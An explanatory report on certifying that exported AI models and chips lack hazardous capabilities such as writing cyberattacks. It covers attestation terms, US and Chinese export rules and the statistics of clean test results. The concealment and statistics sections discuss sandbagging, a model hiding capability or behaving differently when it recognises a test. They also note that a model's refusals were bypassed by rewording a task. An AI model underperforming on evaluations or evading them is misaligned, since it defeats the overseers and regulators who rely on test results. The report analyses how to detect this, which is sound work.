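# Verifying that exported AI models and chips lack specified hazardous capabilities

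## What it means to certify that a capability is absent

A certificate of absence for an AI system is a signed statement that the signer looked for a named dangerous ability, using stated methods and to a stated level of confidence, and did not find it. AI models and the chips that run them are now traded across borders, and an exporting state, an importing state or a regulator may want such a statement before a sale. The practice comes from product regulation, where independent laboratories have long tested and certified radios and electrical equipment. A radio's certificate covers properties that can be measured with an instrument, whereas a certificate of absence has to support a claim about what a general-purpose program cannot do, even when used by people the laboratory does not know.

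Suppose a foreign electricity company wants to buy a coding model so that its engineers can find and repair flaws in the software that runs the grid. The exporting state does not object to that use, but it wants assurance that the model cannot build working cyberattacks, since a copy might reach a criminal group or a hostile intelligence service. The seller says the model can't, but the state would rather not take its word, and the seller would rather not give a government the model's weights, its most valuable file. They therefore ask a testing laboratory to examine the model and certify that it lacks the capability. This is difficult because the buyer wants something very close to what the state wants ruled out, since most of the work of finding a flaw is the same whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it.

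### Who signs, and what a signature means

ISO/IEC 17000, *Conformity assessment* (2020), defines the standard terms for such arrangements. Conformity assessment means demonstrating that an object meets a stated requirement, where the object can be a product, a service, a set of data or a claim. An attestation is the statement someone issues after reviewing the evidence and deciding that it shows the object meets the requirement. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer for NIST, the US standards institute, explains that a test alone is therefore not an attestation. A report that a model failed every exercise in a suite is evidence, but someone must still decide whether it is enough and issue a statement under their name.

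The name for an attestation depends on who issues it. An attestation by the first party, the provider of the object, is a declaration. A consultant whom the provider hires and controls still counts as first party. An attestation by a third party, who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user, is a certification. A second party is someone with a user's interest, such as the buyer. The ISO/IEC standard also lists regulators who protect consumers and the public as an example. On a natural reading, a test by the exporting state's own agency is therefore a second-party activity, and the standard has no name for the resulting attestation.

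Accreditation is a third party's attestation that a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. Surveillance means repeating checks after a statement is issued, to keep it valid. If the object stops meeting the requirement, the issuer can suspend or withdraw the statement. ISO/IEC note that an attestation does not by itself create contractual or other legal obligations, so anyone seeking compensation for a wrong certificate must rely on a contract or statute.

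Merkel's *Self Declaration and Attestation* (2021) calls the supplier's own declaration, made without a third party, by far the most common practice for products worldwide. Carnahan and Phelps say it is generally used when the consequences of a defect are low, suitable penalties exist, or somebody can take bad products off the market. The grid model fits these conditions poorly, because the harm could be large and, if the buyer receives a copy of the file, nobody can take it off the market. That is a good argument for a third party, though Merkel adds that third parties have a financial interest in the assessment business.

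### Removed, concealed or blocked

Suppose the laboratory gives the model a hundred hacking exercises and the model completes none. The model may lack the ability, either because the seller removed it or because training never produced it. The ability may be concealed, meaning that the model has it but does not show it under test. It may be blocked, meaning that a trained refusal, a filter or an access rule stopped the laboratory just as it would stop a customer. Or the laboratory may have tested badly. All of these produce a score of zero, and "free of offensive cyber capability" could describe any of them.

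When safeguards block a capability that the model still has, a certificate can make only a modest claim. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) distinguish inability arguments, which hold that a system cannot do something even without safeguards, from control arguments, which hold that it cannot do it with the existing safeguards in place. According to *Safety Cases* (2024), an inability argument has to hold even if the developer published the model and removed every restriction. A certificate for a blocked capability is as much about the seller's service as about the model, so the right evidence is an attack on the safeguards by skilled people, together with some proof that the seller will keep the safeguards running.

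Concealed capabilities call for a different kind of evidence, which the laboratory must supply through elicitation, a determined effort to bring out the model's full ability with prompts, tools and further training. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging, and *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term to include a model hiding a capability to avoid deployment restrictions. Goemans and colleagues still treated this as hypothetical in 2024, but researchers have since built sandbagging models on purpose to test whether auditors can identify them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes several ways sandbagging could arise. A capable model might do it strategically. A developer might cause it by accident, for instance through a shallow attempt at removal that leaves the ability in place. Or someone might train a model to fail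 the tests, which an export certificate has to take seriously because a seller who needs the certificate has a motive to do so.

Removal is the strongest claim, and the hardest to pin down. The research field that pursues it goes by the name of machine unlearning, a term that Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, want to reserve for one exact guarantee. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Unlearning succeeds if the altered model M′ is nearly indistinguishable from a model M₀ trained from scratch on D without F:

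distance(M′, M₀) ≤ τ

where τ is a tolerance fixed in advance and the distance compares the two models' parameters or their behaviour, taken as probability distributions because training is partly random. Many published evaluations check something much weaker, namely whether the model still gives the right answer to a set of questions about F. A model that refuses every question passes that check perfectly.

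Even the exact guarantee covers only the influence of particular data, while an exporting state needs to know whether the model has an ability. Yoon and colleagues accept that a model may keep a capability after unlearning if the retrained model M₀ would also have it. A coding model that was never trained on attack code might still work out an attack from what it learned about ordinary software. A certificate of removal therefore needs direct evidence about the ability. The most telling evidence is an attempt to restore it, with a report of the data, computing and skill this took (the recovery cost).

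In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) grade unlearning methods on three levels: suppressing the behaviour, weakening the internal representation, and true forgetting. They judge that hazardous knowledge needs true forgetting, and they found no method that reliably achieves it. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) warned policymakers against treating removal and the suppression of outputs as interchangeable.

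### What the laboratory can do and see

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) defines a capability evaluation as a measurement of whether, and to what degree, a model can solve specific tasks. Nobody can test "building cyberattacks" in general, so evaluators choose narrower tasks that they can score. Goemans and colleagues start from a risk model with an attacker, a method and a target. In their example, a technical person without security expertise uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. They then pick proxy tasks, such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to retrieve a string hidden in a practice system. The pass mark is the performance of the next more skilled class of attacker. If the model cannot raise the non-expert to that level, the claim that the capability is absent stands. Each step rests on a disputable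 assumption. The exercises may not resemble a real power grid, the pass mark may not match what the more skilled attackers manage in practice, and an evaluator under commercial pressure may favour tasks that the model does badly.

A laboratory could in principle argue from an understanding of the model's inner workings instead of running the exercises, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* finds current techniques for reading those workings inadequate for verifying them reliably to other parties.

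How much a test can find also depends on the evaluator's access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads outputs, sometimes from a special version without refusal training. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each word, and the option to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. With white-box access, the evaluator can see and alter everything inside the model and retrain it towards any goal. Black-box querying cannot cover every possible input, so a clean result depends heavily on which techniques the evaluator tried. White-box methods can find dangerous abilities that querying misses, but they also give the evaluator more chance to reconstruct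 the seller's secrets, so sellers grant white-box access sparingly. Time also limits testing. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most models, and outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

A buyer who downloads a model has permanent white-box access to it. A laboratory that only sent queries to the model has tested it under easier conditions than it will be exposed to after export, and the laboratory should state this in the certificate.

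### What crosses the border

AI trade takes several forms, and they leave the seller with very different amounts of control.

| What the buyer gets | What the seller still controls | What a certificate could cover |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights (the model's numerical parameters) | Nothing technical; only licence terms and the threat of a lawsuit | Removal; the buyer can strip out refusals and filters |
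| A copy hosted abroad | Filters, logs and updates if the seller runs the servers; the host has physical custody | Removal, and blocking for as long as the safeguards run and the weights stay put |
| Access over the internet | The model version, the filters, the accounts and the off switch | Removal or blocking, for as long as the seller keeps the service unchanged |
| Chips | Support, software updates and contract terms | A performance limit, or the lack of hidden functions; nothing about the models that run on them |
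| Rented computing | The machines and the customer's account | How much computing a customer gets; the model is the customer's own |

Control over an online service is strong but can be imprecise. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required licences for foreign access to two Anthropic models. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the company could not block only foreign persons at short notice, so it disabled the models for every user. Published weights cannot be disabled this way, and a July 2026 article in the National Law Review notes that anyone can download the leading Chinese models and host them anywhere. For a copy hosted abroad, the UN board describes two partial remedies. One is confidential computing, a chip feature that lets two sides run agreed code on each other's private inputs, though it is probably not secure against every state. The other is a neutral data centre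 that the parties build and guard together.

Sales often mix these forms. Companies submitted 78 applications to a US programme for exporting packages of hardware, data, models, cybersecurity and applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). One such package could need separate certificates for the chips and the model.

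An export licence is a government's permission for a particular export, usually with conditions. Until 2026 the licences that mattered for AI covered chips and computing. The June order was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). A certificate states a fact about an item, while a licence sets who may have the item and for what use. Many licence conditions are end-use controls, which depend on the customer's conduct, so testing the item cannot show whether they are met. Under a US rule of November 2026, for example, chips already installed in a foreign data centre can need fresh authorisation if their use changes, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA,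 describes compulsory certification before release as a form of licensing.

### Five links

Merkel reduces conformity assessment to four questions: how should the thing perform, how do we know that it does, who vouches for it, and will it still perform that way later? Because software is so easy to copy and alter, we must also ask exactly which item was assessed. A certificate of absence therefore needs a precise claim, an identified item, a test, a signature, and monitoring for later change. If any of these fails, so does the certificate. Each later section examines one or more of them.

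The claim has to name the ability, the threshold, the kind of user and the effort allowed. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate an overly narrow claim with a safety standard that covers a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element. A claim that the grid model cannot write malware would likewise not cover the discovery of flaws. Tense also matters because ISO/IEC distinguish verification, which can confirm results already obtained, from validation, which can confirm that a claim about a future use is plausible. Verification can confirm that "the model failed these tests in March," but the claim that "the model cannot build attacks" depends on validation because it extends to future use.

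Certifying an AI model requires identifying exactly which version was tested. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the tested version differs from the released one. Smaller changes can also matter. Yoon and colleagues cite work in which quantization, a routine compression of a model's numbers, exposed information that an unlearning method had supposedly erased. A certifier therefore has to treat the compressed copy as a separate item.

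A reader needs to know the test's sensitivity, which is the probability that it finds the capability when the capability is present. Without that figure, the reader can conclude little from a clean result. The signature should let the reader identify the issuer, the item, the requirement and the person who signed, as Merkel lists for an ordinary supplier's declaration. Accreditation would add a reason to believe that the signer is competent.

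AI differs most from older goods in how it can be monitored after certification. US rules require the bodies that certify radio transmitters to obtain samples from suppliers or the market after approval and check them again. A certifier could do much the same with an online model. If the weights have been downloaded, it can withdraw the certificate, but people will still have their copies. The certificate can also become outdated even if the weights don't change, because a new prompting method or better tools may draw out a capability that the laboratory could not. Goemans and colleagues therefore want safety cases for open models to include more foresight, and capability thresholds to be conservative enough to allow for improvements that outsiders don't disclose.

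## How export rules describe a hazardous AI model

Governments define hazardous AI models in their export control lists, and a laboratory needs such a definition before it can certify that a hazardous capability is absent. The United States added the weights of the largest closed models to its list in January 2025 and removed them in November 2026. China published a draft with 23 AI entries in October 2026. Governments have described dangerous models in four main ways: by the computation used to train them, by their size or rank, by something they can do, and by their product name. To avoid a control, a seller has to show that the description does not fit the model. Depending on the description, this requires either checking records or making a claim about everything the model might ever do.

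### Training computation

The entry on the US control list was Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. It was part of the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 13 January 2025. According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, it covered the weights of models whose training reached 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning. Exporting these weights to any destination required a licence, with an exception for companies based in listed favoured countries. The control also applied to weights that foreign companies produced abroad on chips subject to US rules.

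There were three exemptions. Published weights were free. So was a closed model built on published weights, if the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The percentage is the larger figure only when training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.) Lastly, a closed model was free if a more powerful published model existed, with power again measured in training operations. If C is the training computation of a closed model developed from scratch, and C_open that of the largest published model, the control applied only when

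C ≥ 10²⁶ and C ≥ C_open

The threshold would therefore have risen whenever anyone published a bigger model. Raising it makes sense as trade policy, since there is little point in withholding what everyone can download, but is unrelated to whether the closed model is dangerous.

An exporter could easily measure C. The training logs record it, an auditor can check them against the number of chips and the hours they ran, and the figure needs to be precise only near the threshold. But a low C is weak evidence that a model can't help hackers. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have crossed 10²⁶ operations by 20 October 2026, and that the largest training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵. Yet hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to research by the security firm CrowdStrike described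 in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson). An attestation that this model fell below the US threshold would have been correct, but it would not have protected those organisations.

The further-training allowance was also large, at 10²⁵ operations, or about half the computation used in the largest Chinese training run. A developer could have used all of it to train a model on attack code. Developers can also stay below a computation limit by training a small model on a larger one's answers, or by letting a model work longer on each problem, which makes the model more capable without adding training operations.

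The entry had little chance to be tested in practice. In January 2025 the Bureau believed that no existing model met its criteria, and in May 2025 the government announced that it would not enforce the rule. ChinaTalk says the government rescinded the rule that May, but it was formally removed only by a later rule, effective on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the later rule puts its new controls on chips and data centres.

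### Size and rank

China has kept a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export since 2001. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts six AI technologies that would be banned from export and 17 that would need a licence. The consultation closed on 15 November, and Ding and Anderson still described the text as a draft proposal on 17 November.

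One of the licensed entries covers the core technology of large models, including weights, key checkpoints, source code and architecture. A model falls under it if it meets any of three tests: 10²⁶ training operations, 2 trillion parameters, or a "global leading" level of capability, which a note defines as ranking in the world's top ten. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) attaches a condition to the size test, that the developer trained the model on "important data", a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or public safety. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal and ChinaTalk both treat size and data as separate grounds for control, and the law firm's account is the better guide because it is more detailed. It adds that up to 0.1% of the training data may be important data without triggering the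 data test, if the developer takes security measures, the data does not substantially improve research ability in the field, and the model does not reproduce the data, which is a negative claim about the model's behaviour.

Anyone who holds the file can count its parameters. The size test also catches models that the computation test misses, because many Chinese developers use a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the network works on each piece of text. A common rule of thumb for the operations in a training run is

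C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters active at a time and D the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. Take Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a model from Alibaba whose name indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. By this formula it would reach 10²⁶ operations only after about 175 trillion tokens. A model of the same size that used all its parameters every time would get there after 7 trillion. ChinaTalk names three other Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and Qwen 3.8 Max. It also points out the weakness of the test, which is that developers choose the parameter count and could design a model to come in just under.

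Rank is much harder to establish. ChinaTalk reports that the draft names no ranking body and accepts several measures, including overall performance, specialised abilities, how often people use the model, training efficiency and safety. Under a literal reading, a model could need a licence because it ranks among the ten safest. Its status could also change as soon as a competitor releases a better model. Anyone stating that a model is outside the top ten would have to list the rankings consulted and give a date. A seller could improve a model's chances of staying outside the top ten by keeping it off leaderboards.

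### The exemption for published models

Both countries largely exempt published weights. The Chinese draft excludes technology that is already public and offers automatic licences for publishing new technology. In *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese news magazine, 荣 (2026) applies the draft to two models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, but the rule would barely affect it because its weights are public. ERNIE 5.0 is over the size limit and closed, so the exclusion would not cover it. ChinaTalk expects the exclusion to encourage companies to publish large models before the rule becomes final.

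For a certifier, this exemption is backwards, because evidence that a model lacks hazardous capabilities matters most for downloadable weights, which the seller cannot recall. China's commerce ministry defends the exemption as support for open-source development, which is a real benefit, but it means a developer could release a very capable model without having to show anyone what it can't do. The exemption works as an automatic licence, so on a natural reading it would not cover technology on the prohibited list.

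### A named function

Two entries come much closer to describing what an exporting state fears. One would ban exports of technology for "AI-driven malicious-code generation and mutation". The other would require a licence for "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery", the use of AI to search for exploitable flaws in software.

The wording of the ban is not quite settled. *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (IT之家, 2026) reprints the ministry's questions and answers, in which the list of prohibited items describes code generation as "AI-driven", but the explanation a few paragraphs later describes AI as driving it autonomously. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, uses "AI-driven" in both places. The difference may be loose drafting, but a certifier would have to choose between the wordings, because only "AI-driven" covers a model that needs a skilled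 person's direction to write malware.

It is also unclear when a general model counts as malicious-code "technology". Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to consider technical indicators, actual function, design purpose and each entry's specific conditions. An ordinary coding model is outside the ban if design purpose is decisive, even if users can get it to write malicious code, but most strong coding models could be covered if actual function is decisive. Companies do not seem to be relying on the narrower reading, based on design purpose. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have released models with weaker offensive abilities since the proposal, though fear of misuse gave them another reason.

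Even if the rules were perfectly drafted, ordinary security work would fall on both sides of the line between the two entries. In *Project Glasswing*, the internet-infrastructure company Cloudflare describes trying Anthropic's Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories. Other general-purpose models found many of the same flaws, but they fell short at joining several small flaws into a working attack or establishing whether a flaw was exploitable at all. Mythos Preview could do both, writing code to trigger a suspected flaw, running it, and trying again if it failed. Cloudflare's engineers valued these demonstrations because they reduced the time spent on false alarms. A defender will therefore pay more for a tool that proves its findings, but writing the proof moves the tool from vulnerability discovery towards the banned entry.

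There is a logical reason why a function is harder to deny than a number. "Training took fewer than 10²⁶ operations" concerns one past event, and a complete log settles it. "This model cannot generate malicious code" concerns every prompt p, every set of tools t and every course of further training r that a user might try:

for all p, t and r within a stated effort: performance(p, t, r) < threshold

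No finite number of failed tests can prove that a model lacks a hazardous capability, because one later success would refute the claim. If the export rule sets neither a limit on the effort used to elicit the capability nor a threshold for the performance that counts as hazardous, the seller doesn't know what it is claiming the model can't do.

The draft's entries for AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks in many steps, show how a ministry can narrow such a claim. As 荣 reports them, one test is whether an agent can break a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete 90% of the subtasks. Others cover coordinating 60 agents at once or choosing among 200 outside tools. A laboratory can measure all of this, but the scores depend on which tasks it sets. The evaluator also has to worry about deliberate underperformance, because the seller wants a low score and an agent that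 completes 89% of its subtasks would escape the planning test. An agent that reaches a high-performance level moves from the licensed list to the banned one if its main use is in critical information infrastructure, defence or core government work, and the evaluator cannot determine that use by testing the agent.

Exporters already have to make these judgements. Since 16 October they have had to register any export of a listed technology, including one already under way, if it involves selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad or transferring control of its owner to a foreign party. The ministry can add further cases. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, so the ministry receives a first-party declaration not backed by any test. 玉渊谭天's *中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a state-media commentary, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered without difficulty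 and then went ahead with open-source releases and foreign licensing. It also argues that risk assessment under such rules must be independently verifiable, which self-registration is not.

### A named product

A government can also name a specific model instead of defining what counts as hazardous. The US Commerce Department did this in a June 2026 order on two Anthropic models and had withdrawn the order by early July, according to 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade bulletin from Shenzhen. Naming a model lets officials act quickly, on evidence they need not publish. The exporter then has to determine whether a file is the named model, or a copy or descendant of it. Comparing files can identify an exact copy, but not a retrained version under a new name or a different model that learned from the first one's answers. A buyer also can't infer what a model can do from its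 absence from the list, since officials may not have looked at it yet.

### Whether online access is an export

The Chinese draft covers restricted technology that moves from China to another country. The ministry says that offering a restricted large model through a website, an app or a programming interface, where a foreign customer never receives the weights, is not a technology export. Installing the model on servers abroad is an export, although a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains that the draft distinguishes using a model's functions from obtaining the technology. The ministry also excludes "lightweight" versions that run on a customer's device, but the firm warns that the ministry has not fully defined them, so a seller might apply the label too broadly.

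US policy on remote access has been less consistent. ECCN 4E091 controlled model weights, so on its face a company could keep the weights in the United States and answer queries from users anywhere. The June 2026 order required licences for foreign access itself. The November data-centre rule makes some chip exports depend on how much remote computing the data centre provides to companies based in China and certain other countries.

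The Chinese distinction is clear and easy to audit, but it depends on whether the model file is transferred rather than on the harm the model can do. A working attack is equally usable whether a criminal got it through a web page or by running the model at home. The seller's control over an online service is a fair reason to treat it more lightly, but Cloudflare's experience suggests that the model's own refusals are an unreliable safeguard. Mythos Preview sometimes refused a task and then accepted the same task in different words. The ministry's assurance also mentions only *restricted* large models, so it may not protect an online service that officials classed as malicious-code technology.

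### One model under each rule

The coding model that the foreign electricity company wants to buy shows how much these descriptions differ. Suppose it has 1.2 trillion parameters, 60 billion of them active, and that its developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens. Training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations by the rule of thumb. The model ranks eighth on a public coding leaderboard. It finds flaws in grid software and writes a short program to demonstrate each one. Its weights are closed, but the seller wants to deliver them to the company.

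| Description | Result for the grid model | What the seller must show to escape control |
|---|---|---|
| US: 10²⁶ operations (repealed) | Free, at about 11% of the threshold | Training logs |
| China: 10²⁶ operations or 2 trillion parameters | Free | Logs and a parameter count |
| China: top ten | Licence, if the coding leaderboard counts | Its place in every relevant ranking on a given date |
| China: agent scores | Licence if it passes a test; possibly a ban for use in infrastructure | Low scores on tasks that an evaluator trusts, or a different use |
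| China: vulnerability discovery | Probably a licence, depending on the entry's conditions | That it cannot find flaws, which is what the buyer is paying for |
| China: malicious code | Unclear; a ban if the demonstration programs count | That no realistic effort gets a working attack out of it |
| Named product | Free until a government names it | That it is neither a named model nor derived from one |

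The seller can change several of these answers without changing what the model can do. Adding 800 billion rarely used parameters would make the model large enough for the size test to cover it. Publishing the weights would qualify it for an automatic licence for the restricted entries, and serving it from China would take it outside the large-model controls. The possible ban on infrastructure agents depends on whether a foreign power grid counts as "national" critical infrastructure, which may mean only China's own.

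None of these changes helps much with the malicious-code entry. The seller could argue that the model's purpose is repair, which is true but doesn't limit what a thief could do with the file. Or the seller could try to remove the model's ability to write working attacks. The buyer would then get a list of suspected flaws without proof that any of them matters, and the laboratory would have to establish that the ability was gone.

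## How much a clean test result can prove

Suppose the seller has tried to remove the grid model's ability to write working attacks, and the altered model then fails all 100 of the laboratory's attack-writing exercises. If the laboratory drew the exercises at random, it can use this result to calculate a statistical upper limit on how often the model would succeed at others of the same kind. This method works well for a batch of chips, which is easy to sample at random, but much less well for a model, because hackers don't pick their prompts at random.

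### No failures in n trials

Let p be the share of all such exercises that the model can complete. One randomly drawn exercise defeats the model with probability 1 − p, so n independent exercises all defeat it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any value of p that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit, known as the zero-failure bound:

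p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 100 clean exercises the limit is 2.95%, so the model might still complete one exercise in 34. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 clean exercises, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, reports that its evaluator wrongly admitted none of 20 components, which puts an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of wrong admissions. The safety claim passed because this limit was under the 20% tolerance fixed beforehand. The paper adds that the limit guarantees nothing about kinds of component outside the test.

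The 95% means that, over many tests, a laboratory that always follows this procedure will pass at most 5% of the models whose true rate is above the limit. The chance that the grid model is below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the laboratory knew about the model beforehand.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should shift the odds between a harm rate of p and a rate half as high. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, a clean result cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14 if p is 1%, but by less than a quarter if p is 0.1%. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds once p is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Bigger benchmarks are therefore a poor way to rule out rare harms, though they work well for common ones.

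### Drawing from a batch

US export rules let a laboratory test a sample of chips instead of the whole batch. Suppose a batch of N chips contains D altered ones, and the laboratory draws n at random without putting any back. The chance that it misses all the altered chips is the number of ways to choose n good chips, divided by the number of ways to choose any n chips:

P(miss) = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

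Plant-health inspectors use the same arithmetic for crates of fruit. IPPC's *Methodologies for sampling of consignments* (2016), the international standard ISPM 31, lists the required sample sizes in tables. The last row below comes directly from the formula, because the chance of drawing one particular chip is n/N.

| Altered chips in a batch of 10,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
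|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | 59 |
| 100 (1%) | 294 |
| 50 (0.5%) | 581 |
| 10 (0.1%) | 2,588 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

If the threshold is a percentage, the number of samples needed hardly depends on the size of the batch. For batches of 200,000 or more, 298 samples are enough to detect alterations in 1% of the chips, but 1% of 200,000 is 2,000 altered chips. If the threshold is a fixed number of chips, the laboratory has to test a roughly constant share of the batch. Sampling therefore works well for checking a performance limit, because chips of one design normally all comply or all break it. It works badly for finding hidden alterations, because a hostile seller might need to alter only the few chips that will end up in a ministry's data centre.

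Random selection does protect against some cheating. A seller who alters 100 chips can't improve the odds of escaping detection by choosing which 100, provided the laboratory draws its sample from the whole batch after the seller has handed it over. The laboratory loses this protection if it samples whole cartons instead of individual chips. If the batch comes in 100 cartons of 100 chips and all the altered chips are in one carton, drawing 300 chips individually has a more than 95% chance of finding at least one, while opening three whole cartons has a 3% chance. IPPC also warns against haphazard picking, which feels random to the inspector but may not be. Inspectors who search the likeliest places may find more altered chips, but they can't then estimate how many remain in the rest of the batch.

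### Tests that miss

So far the arithmetic has assumed that a test always recognises an altered chip. The plant-health standard advises against assuming this, and gives 80% as an example of a realistic figure. USDA APHIS's *More Information about the Animal and Premises Sample Size Tables*, from the US animal-health agency, uses a formula that Cannon published in 2001. With c for the desired confidence and Se for the test's sensitivity, it reads

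n = [1 − (1 − c)^(1/D)] × [N − ½(Se × D − 1)] / Se

For 100 altered chips in 10,000, a perfect test needs 294 samples and a test with 80% sensitivity needs 368. That is a modest price, because there are many altered chips and the laboratory has to catch only one. With a single altered chip, the test's sensitivity becomes a ceiling. Sergeant (2012), in *Important formulae for surveillance*, gives the chance of detection when an inspector tests every item:

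1 − (1 − Se)^D

When D is 1, this equals Se. If a laboratory examines all 10,000 chips once with a test that has 90% sensitivity, it still has only a 90% chance of finding the altered one.

An AI model is a batch of one. Either it has the capability or it doesn't, so everything depends on the sensitivity of the whole examination, including the choice of exercises, the testers' skill, the tools, the time allowed and the scoring. Let h be the probability, before testing, that the model has the capability. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a clean result is

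P(capable | clean) = h(1 − Se) / [h(1 − Se) + (1 − h)]

The formula assumes that there are no false alarms, which is reasonable if the laboratory checks every apparent attack by running it. With h at 50% and Se at 90%, a clean result leaves a 9.1% chance that the model has the capability. If the exporting state had started with h at 90%, perhaps because the seller's previous model was very good at hacking, the same result would leave a 47% chance. An exporter and an importer who both accept the same certificate can therefore reasonably disagree about whether the model is safe to ship.

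Running more tests helps if their errors are independent. They may not be. Suppose that 5% of capable models would get past every available test, because every laboratory uses the same exercises or because the model behaves differently whenever it recognises a test. If each test still has 90% sensitivity overall, the remaining probability of a capable model falls as follows, starting from 50%:

| Clean tests | Independent errors | 5% shared blind spot |
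|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Any larger number | Approaches zero | Never below 4.76% |

If a model has a 50% prior chance of being capable and the examination as a whole misses 5% of capable models, Bayes' rule gives a floor of 0.025/0.525, or about 4.8%, on the probability that a model with clean results is capable. Kaur makes a similar point about a model that adopts one strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested. That strategy affects every test result, which limits what the results can reveal in total, however many there are. A fourth run of the same kind of test adds almost nothing, so catching more of the capable models that were missed takes a different kind of test.

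A seller who may choose which report to submit also gains a lot from repeated testing. If five laboratories each have an independent 10% chance of missing a dangerous model's hazardous capability, there is a 41% chance that at least one will issue a clean report. IPPC treats it as unacceptable to repeat a correctly conducted sampling in the hope of a different result. To guard against the same practice with models, a certificate should list every examination the seller commissioned.

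A test by skilled attackers can provide more evidence than a large number of fixed prompts. Kaur compares a fixed list of prompts with a campaign by capable attackers that would break 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One clean campaign of this kind provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. (These rates are illustrative and weren't measured on a real campaign.) The campaign's success rate on acceptable models matters as well as its rate on dangerous ones. If a campaign breaks 90% of both kinds, its failure is no evidence of which kind it faced.

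### A country free of a tapeworm

Animal-health authorities have long had to make negative claims of this sort, because a country can justify import restrictions by claiming to be free of a disease. Martin and colleagues set out a general method in *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources*, and *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* still treats it as the reference. The analyst first assumes that the disease is present at a chosen level, called the design prevalence. A branching diagram, called a scenario tree, then maps each route by which an infected animal might be sampled, tested and recognised. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along the branches, allowing for overlap between surveys, to get the sensitivity of the whole surveillance system. Bayes' rule converts that sensitivity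 into a probability that the country is free of the disease.

In *Combining information from surveys of several species*, Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011) applied the method to a fox tapeworm that can kill people. They started from a 50% chance that Sweden was free of the tapeworm and set the design prevalence in foxes at 1%. Ten years of negative results raised the probability of freedom to 99% by December 2009.

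A large sample can still prove little. Inspectors examined 88,009 Swedish pigs, but an inspector was assumed to have only about a 10% chance of noticing the damage and a 20% chance of then sending off a sample, which the laboratory had a 40% chance of identifying. The design prevalence in pigs was also only 1 in 10,000. Together, these figures imply that examining all the pigs had less than a 7% chance of revealing the parasite. The survey included about 30 times as many pigs as foxes, yet a single year's sample of 400 foxes had over a 95% chance of revealing it at the fox design prevalence.

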